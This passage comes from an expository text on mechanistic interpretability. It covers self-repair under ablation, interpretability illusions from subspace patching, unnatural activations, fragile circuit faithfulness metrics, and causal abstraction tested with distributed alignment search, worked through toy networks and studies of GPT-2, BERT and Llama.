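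Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or feedforward block comes after them. The only remaining step that could compensate was the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so normalisation magnifies whatever is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, then

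$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure. Calling this a backup mechanism would be misleading, since it follows from dividing by a smaller number.

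They also traced some of the repair to small groups of neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But in a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so the repair had no fixed circuit.

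Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may be less of a problem for circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so losing even a large fraction of a big effect often won't change the decision. Also, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair. This argument is weaker for components of middling importance, and it fails when a backup compensates fully, as the GPT-2 backups nearly did.

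Ablating several components together partly solves this problem. It reveals the dependence in $y = \max(a, b)$, and Wang and colleagues used it to find the backup name movers, by ablating the heads they already knew about and looking for others that had become important. But with simultaneous redundancy, there may be no known component to start from. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, so testing every larger set is infeasible. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set one component at a time. JuntaLearner, a more recent attempt at the same problem, also corrupts heads in sets.

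Mueller also recommends activating components in runs where they are normally inactive. This is the restoring test described earlier, which finds substitutes such as $a$ and $b$ without searching through sets of components.

Neither method shows which component was responsible in the original run. Ablating $a$ and $b$ together gives the same result whether both were active or one was an idle backup. Keeping the search manageable may also mean missing a few redundant components. Mueller argues that these omissions could bias our picture of what models do, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others.

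### Dependence along a chain

$C$ can depend on $B$, and $B$ on $A$, without $C$ depending on $A$. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had stayed where it was, so the survival did not depend on the boulder.

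In a small network, let $a$ be 1 if the boulder rolls, let $b = a$ be 1 if the hiker ducks, and let $y = \max(1 - a, b)$ be 1 if the hiker survives. When $a$ is 1, setting $b$ to 0 changes $y$ from 1 to 0. Setting $a$ to 0 instead also changes $b$ to 0, but $y$ stays at 1. The boulder affects survival by two routes that cancel, as in the network $h_1 - h_2$.

A chain can also break when there is only one route. Let $a$ and $c$ each be 0 or 1, with

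$$b = a + 2c, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Changing $a$ always changes $b$. If $c$ is 1, replacing $b$ with its value from an input where $c$ is 0 changes $y$. But $a$ only moves $b$ between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, so it never changes $y$.

Mueller cites a result by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that gives conditions under which neither problem occurs. If $B$ depends on $A$ and $C$ depends on $B$, then $C$ also depends on $A$ as long as $A$ can produce every value of $B$ and every path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$. Single neurons and heads in a large network rarely meet these conditions, because each one has many inputs and many paths bypass it. The whole residual stream is closer to a bottleneck, but it is too large a unit to explain much.

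Including every local dependence makes a circuit diagram enormous, but keeping only the components that change the final output can leave out the steps by which the model builds an important intermediate result. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in Pythia-70m that continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but nothing in the diagram led to that feature.

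Mueller reran the search, measuring the activation of this feature instead of the model's logits. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained a feature for numbers in a certain citation format, which may have appeared only because the dataset had many such citations. Mueller advises keeping some local dependencies, using varied text to filter out accidental ones, and reading each arrow as a claim about the two components it joins. A claim about a longer chain needs its own test, such as patching the whole path.

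### Patching one direction

Redundancy and broken chains mostly cause researchers to miss things. Patching part of an activation vector can instead create an effect. Consider a network with input $s$ and

$$h = (s, 0), \qquad y = h_2$$

The output is always 0, so it never depends on $s$. Now patch only the part of $h$ that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, using $s = 1$ as the source and $s = 0$ as the target. The general formula is

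$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Here, $v \cdot h_{\text{source}}$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $v \cdot h_{\text{target}}$ is 0, so the patched vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $y$ becomes 0.5. The output changes because the patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to move $h_2$, which affects $y$. Without the patch, $h_2$ never varies, and $h_1$ varies with $s$ but has no effect on $y$. The diagonal therefore carries no information about $s$ to the output, although the patching result suggests that it does.

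Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's output in a chosen way, to find where the model stores the order of the two names in indirect-object sentences. They patched between sentences that began with "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", and measured how far the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average after patching.

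Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside the feedforward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream just after it. The feedforward block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. For the residual stream, they counted a dimension as unused if it had no effect on the queries of the three name movers.

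| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unused part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

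Removing the unused part of the direction in the feedforward block eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues still found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They argue that such directions probably exist in any feedforward block that lies between two communicating components, whether or not the model uses that block for the task.

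They also found the effect in factual recall. Patching a single direction in GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the patch stopped working when they removed the unused part of that direction. A successful patch, or a successful edit to one layer's weights, is therefore poor evidence that the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They describe these results as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for an illusion also condemns good explanations. Their example is a toy network from the original paper:

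$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Patching $h_3$ from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 5, the correct output for $x = 5$, so the natural explanation is that $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has an unused part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, because adding any multiple of it to $h$ leaves $y$ unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change from 1 to 5.

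This calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ to that length gives 5, the full effect. But the remaining part of the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ points the same way, so that direction passes the test too. When the whole of $h$ carries the signal, removing the unused part can't separate a good explanation from a bad one. The test is more informative in GPT-2's feedforward block, where patching the whole activation does not reproduce the effect.

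Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. They regard the result for the direction in the feedforward block as a failure to find anything, because it flipped only 4.2% of predictions. They also object that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate small changes. If only two names are possible and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size still matters for one component, because several components often contribute to the same signal and three such shifts would change the answer.

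Wu and colleagues point out that each direction for factual recall came from a single pair of facts. Training could have found a way to force one particular answer, so they recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object experiment, which tested on new names, objects and templates.

The two groups mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Wu and colleagues could flip about 70% of predictions through the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% through the feedforward activations. The groups disagree about what to call an effect that depends on a direction the model does not normally use. One could also describe the network $y = h_2$ as having two diagonal directions, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that effects would cancel exactly in block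 after block of a trained model, especially since random weights give the same result.

The range of permitted interventions matters more than the label for questions about causal dependence. In the two-dimensional example, $y$ depends on the diagonal part of $h$ if experimenters may set that part freely. Patching the whole of $h$ shows that $y$ does not depend on $s$, because $h$ becomes $(1, 0)$ and $y$ stays at 0.

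### Activations that no input produces

No input to that network produces the patched vector $(0.5, 0.5)$, since $h_2$ is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contains the result of every such swap.

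Grant and colleagues then compared natural activations in real language models with activations altered by three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and patching along directions found by DAS. They measured how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the natural baseline.

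An unnatural activation is not always a problem. If it differs from a natural one only in directions that later layers don't use, the output is unaffected. But it can also switch on a part of the network that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues constructed an example with three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

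The network chooses class A if their sum is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. An experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
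| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention makes the network choose A, but it does so through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. Someone who only checked the output would think they had found how the network recognises class A.

Moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes this effect, and Grant and colleagues suggest such projections as a safeguard. In this example, the nearest mixture is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the midpoint of the two A states. All three units are zero at this point, so the network classifies it as B. A mixture of natural activations can thus be unnatural too, which is also a reason to be careful with mean ablation.

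An intervention may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context variable and a third class to the example. The altered state still gave class A when the variable was low, but between 0.75 and 1 it gave the third class, which the unaltered state would not have done. Researchers who tested only low values would have missed this side effect.

A partial remedy is to add a training term to DAS that favors patched activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight made patched activations more natural without reducing the success rate. On a synthetic task, training with a version of this term alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the success rate stayed above 99%. Directions that produced more natural activations also worked better on classes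 outside their training data. But greater similarity doesn't guarantee that every hidden path stays inactive. All of the harmful cases in the study are constructed, and it is unclear how often unnatural activations lead to wrong conclusions about real models.

Some software now checks for them automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's normal activations. It then computes

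$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

for a patched activation $a$ and flags it if $D$ is above 2. A flagged patch counts as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two runs. Both thresholds are questionable. In $d$ dimensions, $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ even for normal activations, or 8 for a head with 64 dimensions, so a cutoff of 2 would flag almost everything. And a large effect is what one would expect from a component that really matters, so it can't show by itself that the patch used a hidden path.

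Simpler precautions also help. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, which can change the size of the residual stream the most. Zero-ablating one head of Pythia-160M could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been promoting that token. They also suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed, or patching a single path so that fewer components receive an unusual input.

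### How the measurement changes the circuit

Even when an intervention is reasonable, its details can change the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, where the replacement values came from, and which token positions they changed.

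They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference in the original study. Scores were substantially higher when they cut the connections outside the circuit instead of ablating the heads outside it. The version closest to the original hypothesis cut connections only at the positions that the circuit specifies, yet its median score was well over 100%. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at specified positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Wang and colleagues might have settled on different components if they had started with one of these procedures.

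Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second, and they rose with the number of examples used to compute the mean activations. They also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 300%, which average 175%.

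Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model poorly on many individual prompts. A few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore come from mixing prompts on which the circuit is much too strong with others on which it is much too weak.

Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. A program called Tracr converted a known algorithm directly into the model's weights, without training, so we know how the model works. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and breaks the model, so by this test the connection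 belongs in the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with those from another input, which are identical, so the connection appears unnecessary.

An earlier study graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the methods relied on resampling, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit and had all of them test connections, all three scored perfectly. For indirect objects, a zero-ablation circuit would similarly include whatever leads GPT-2 to predict a name, while a mean-ablation circuit would leave that out and cover how the model picks which name. Neither circuit is wrong, but researchers have to say which question they are asking. Joshi and colleagues write that circuit discovery supports a claim about the chosen ablation on the prompts tested, and that other circuits may fit the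 same evidence.

Sampling error is a separate problem that more data can reduce. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. The average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so in roughly one in six sets of 25 prompts, the ablation would appear to raise the logit difference. With 400 prompts, the standard error is 0.025 and this would almost never happen.

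Searching through many connections makes false positives more likely. If none of GPT-2 small's 28,512 possible connections between heads had any effect, about 650 would still have an average measured effect more than two standard errors above zero by chance. To guard against this, researchers can choose components using one set of prompts and measure their effects using another. When Tiwari and colleagues split their data this way, the difference between their two groups of truthfulness features shrank considerably.

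## How can a network be tested against a compositional algorithm?

A circuit lists the components that affect a behaviour, but not what they compute. Suppose two networks add three numbers, one by adding the first two and then the third, the other by adding the last two and then the first. Ablation could find important components in both without showing which sum each network computes first. To find out, researchers write an algorithm with named intermediate variables and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm does. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

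### Aligning a network with an algorithm

The theory treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. The network is the low-level model $L$, whose variables are its activations, and the algorithm is the high-level model $H$, which has far fewer variables. An alignment connects them by assigning each variable $X$ of the algorithm a group of activations $\Pi_X$ and a function $\pi_X$ that translates the values of those activations into a value of $X$. The groups don't overlap, and they need not include every activation.

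A task called hierarchical equality provides a small example. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get "yes", and (A, B, C, C) gets "no". The obvious algorithm computes $E_1$ (whether the first pair matches) and $E_2$ (whether the second does), then checks whether they are the same. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. In a simplified version, each object is 0 or 1, and

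$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$
$$y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)| - 0.99\,(h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$$

The network answers "no" if $y$ is positive and "yes" otherwise. If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0; otherwise, one of them is 1. The alignment therefore assigns $\{h_1, h_2\}$ to $E_1$, with (0, 0) meaning "match" and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) meaning "no match". It assigns $\{h_3, h_4\}$ to $E_2$ in the same way.

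Let $\tau$ be the map that translates a full state of the network by applying every $\pi_X$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Write $L_i$ for the network under intervention $i$, and Run for the values that all the variables take. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

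for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match and $y$ is 0. Setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to (1, 0) makes $y = 1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, so the network's answer changes to "no". In the algorithm, setting $E_1$ to "no match" while $E_2$ stays at "match" also gives "no". On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), the same intervention makes $y = 0 - 1.98 = -1.98$, so the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes", as does the algorithm's.

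Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment consists of dropping some variables, grouping others, and merging values. Here, merging discards which object in a pair was larger, but this does not affect the answer. The alignment also leaves some states untranslated. No input makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ both 1, so the claim that the network follows the algorithm does not cover that state.

### Swapping an intermediate value

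In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which activations stand for which values in the algorithm. An interchange intervention doesn't require decoding the activations. The experimenter patches the candidate activations from a source input into a base input and makes the matching swap in the algorithm. This assumes that the activations stand for whatever value the algorithm has on the source input. If two inputs produced the same activations but different values in the algorithm, the assumption would be false, and the algorithm would not be a valid abstraction of the network.

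Suppose the algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. Swapping the source's $S$ into the base run gives $9 + 3 = 12$, so patching the network's candidate for $S$ should also make it output 12.

Getting 12 is less informative than it seems, because each number in this source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. Replacing any two of the three numbers would give 12. A source such as (2, 4, 7) gives a different output for each combination:

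| What the patched activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ only | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ only | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ only | 9 | 10 |
| $a$ and $b$, or their sum | 12 | 9 |
| $a$ and $c$, or their sum | 12 | 11 |
| $b$ and $c$, or their sum | 12 | 12 |
| All three, or their sum | 15 | 13 |

A single swap therefore can't establish much, and researchers test many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If $N$ is the group of activations that might carry $S$, and $P$ is the set of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$, then

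$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,L(b \mid do(N = N(s))) = H(b \mid do(S = S(s)))\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just the network's ordinary agreement with the algorithm.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a perfect score shows a match only for the alignment the researcher chose. A low score might mean that the researcher chose the wrong alignment. Even a perfect score would leave each of the last four rows of the table ambiguous, because activations that store $a$ and $b$ separately pass the same swaps as activations that store their sum.

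### Language inference with a known tree

In 2021, Geiger and others used interchange interventions to study a language model on the Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference (MQNLI) dataset. Each example has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". Blanks replace missing words, so "stale bread" in one sentence lines up with a blank and "bread" in the other.

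The dataset is built from a tree-shaped causal model that computes the relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences. This model gives researchers a known algorithm for the task, and each branching point in the tree is an intermediate variable they can look for in a network.

For example, suppose the base input pairs "some baker eats some stale bread" with "some baker eats some bread". The first sentence entails the second because stale bread is a kind of bread. The source input has "bread" in the first sentence and "stale bread" in the second. Copying only the relation between these phrases from the source run into the base run changes the tree's answer from entailment to neutral. If a network stores this relation in some group of activations, patching those activations from the source run into the base run should change its answer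 in the same way.

Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an existing language model, on MQNLI. The model reached about 90% accuracy on test examples, the best result on the dataset at the time. Interchange interventions showed that it had realised parts of the tree. It partly represented the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread". A simpler baseline model showed none of the tree's structure. BERT matched more of the algorithm and performed better, but a comparison of two models can't show that the match caused the better performance. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed training BERT to represent these relations fully, in the hope that it would then solve the task perfectly.

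A partial match may occur because BERT computes the relation for only some phrases, or because it stores the relation in a form that swapping groups of neurons can't isolate.

### Finding variables spread over many neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how the second problem can arise in a network with two hidden neurons. It takes inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and computes

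$$H_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad H_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

The network outputs "true" if $H_1 + H_2$ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network correctly computes "$p$ and $q$".

Now suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we swap in the source's $p$. The algorithm gives "true", since both inputs are now 1. If we treat $H_1$ as the network's copy of $p$, the swap gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network outputs "false". The swap fails because $H_2$ also contains part of $p$ and still has its value from the base.

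The two neurons hold $p$ and $q$ in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the vector $(H_1, H_2)$ back gives new coordinates $(Y_1, Y_2)$ that equal $p$ and $q$ exactly. If we swap $Y_1$ and then undo the rotation, the neurons become (0.60, 1.28), their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm does describe this network, but only in the new coordinates.

This example also shows why a fairly high IIA can be misleading. The alignment is wrong, but swapping $H_1$ still gives the right output for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 94%. A network that always output "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm gives "true" after only four of the 16 swaps. The wrong alignment fails on one of those four.

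A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can guess the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find directions in GPT-2, learns it as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network where it might be, and the number of dimensions $k$ that it might occupy.
2. Collect many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the algorithm to compute the output after the swap.
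3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, undo the rotation and finish the run.
4. Measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce this error. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the error stops falling, then compute IIA, ideally on new pairs.

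If the $k$ columns of $R$ are the perpendicular unit vectors that the search has learned, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + R\,(R^{\top} h_s - R^{\top} h_b)$$

With $k = 1$, this is the formula for patching a single direction. Researchers can test two variables at once by giving each its own $k$ dimensions and its own source input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat a low error as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Whether it is sufficient is disputed.

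### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with a random vector for each object. The network solved the task perfectly, even with vectors it had not seen in training. They then used DAS to compare it with three algorithms that also solve the task. The scores below are the best for each layer across several network sizes and values of $k$. Chance is about 0.5.

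| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first layer matches the obvious algorithm. The second row doesn't support a rival algorithm, because an algorithm with both variables also contains the first one. Accuracy falls in the second layer, probably because the network has already started to combine the two results. These scores come from the same pairs that DAS learned from, so they may be slightly too high.

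No alignment with separate groups of neurons came close. A search through blocks of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the grouping closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The network had the algorithm's variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also checked whether the part of the layer that represents "the first pair matches" stores the two objects separately. They searched for a smaller subspace within it that would let them swap the first object alone. Accuracy was at most 0.51, so the network had apparently discarded the objects and kept only the relation between them.

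The same check gave a different result for a language task. The model was a BERT trained on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first entails the second because every taxi is a car. If the sentences contain "not", the direction reverses, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The algorithm's two variables are whether the original word entails its replacement and whether the sentences contain a negation.

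In BERT's ninth layer, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 1.00. But the second search split the supposed entailment variable into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so these dimensions could pass the test without representing entailment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a "data structure" that holds two words. The second search resolves the ambiguity, which is the same as the one with $a$, $b$ and their sum.

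They also ran DAS on untrained networks that scored at chance on the equality task. DAS couldn't improve IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. High IIA is therefore more convincing in a narrow layer, which has fewer random mechanisms for DAS to find.

### How a language model adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What is six months after August?" Two algorithms were plausible. Llama represents the months in a circle at the word "August", so it could move six steps around that circle. Or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The researchers also tested weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary addition. For steps of up to one full cycle, the model answered 82% of questions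 about months correctly, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

They trained DAS separately for each task at the last token of the question. Just before the feedforward block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months with an IIA above 95%. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" made the model answer "December". After that block, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, and the answer became swappable. The results for weekdays, hours and addition were very similar. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. This doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, because both have a starting month, a number of months and an answer.

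Only the second algorithm has a sum such as 14 as an intermediate variable. To look for this sum, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between different tasks, changing only the dimensions that DAS had found for both tasks' outputs. If the model converts sums to months, patching from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February". Around layer 18, these patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three cyclic tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without patching.

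Patching activations from a month question into an addition prompt gave clearer evidence. With "six months after August" as the source, the model tended to output 14, although the addition prompt contained different numbers. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", yet patching from them produced different numbers. The activations must therefore carry more than the final month. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (sum 30), patching produced the right sum in 63% of cases. On many of these questions, the model apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

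In these experiments, the model sometimes output 114 instead of 14, and Feucht and colleagues' overall success rate of more than 60% counts both. The way the model represents sums suggests a reason. It places a sum $n$ on several circles at once, with coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where the period $T$ is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months, because the sums are so small.

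These periods suit ordinary decimal addition, whereas a period of 12 would suit counting months. The circle of months reappears at the last token, but the researchers couldn't reliably find it there until layers 22–25, well after the model had combined the inputs. They also trained probes on addition prompts alone to find the decimal circles, then used the directions the probes found to change the sums in the other tasks. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn "July" into "June". The predictions generally moved towards the intended answers, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. So the circles affect the answer, but may not determine it alone.

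Finally, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in the addition in all four tasks. These neurons make up about 0.2% of that layer's feedforward block and fall into groups, each of which computes the sum for one period. The swaps between tasks showed that the model uses a different algorithm from the one the circular arrangement of months had suggested.

### What it is to implement a computation

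Philosophers asked what makes a physical system carry out a particular computation long before anyone could run such tests. An early answer required only that the system's states map to the computation's states so that changes in the system mirror steps in the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, with matching causal relations between them.

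*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define "matching" precisely. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation, such as a rotation in DAS, redescribes the system's state in new variables without losing information. The paper treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, which shows what would happen if something were different. A causal abstraction lets us work this out for changes to any variable in the algorithm.

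On this account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations between their variables we permit. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for hierarchical equality with two intermediate variables. $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The circuit outputs $D_2$ and never uses $D_1$. We can still recover the variables of the obvious algorithm, $E_1$ and $E_2$, which record whether the first and second pairs match. $E_1$ is $D_1$, and $E_2$ is true exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the same. With this translation, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, in which the answer depends on $E_1$, even though changing $D_1$ alone would not affect the circuit's output. To set $E_1$ in the circuit, an experimenter has to rewrite the function that computes $D_2$. Permitting only linear translations,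 such as rotations, would rule this case out.

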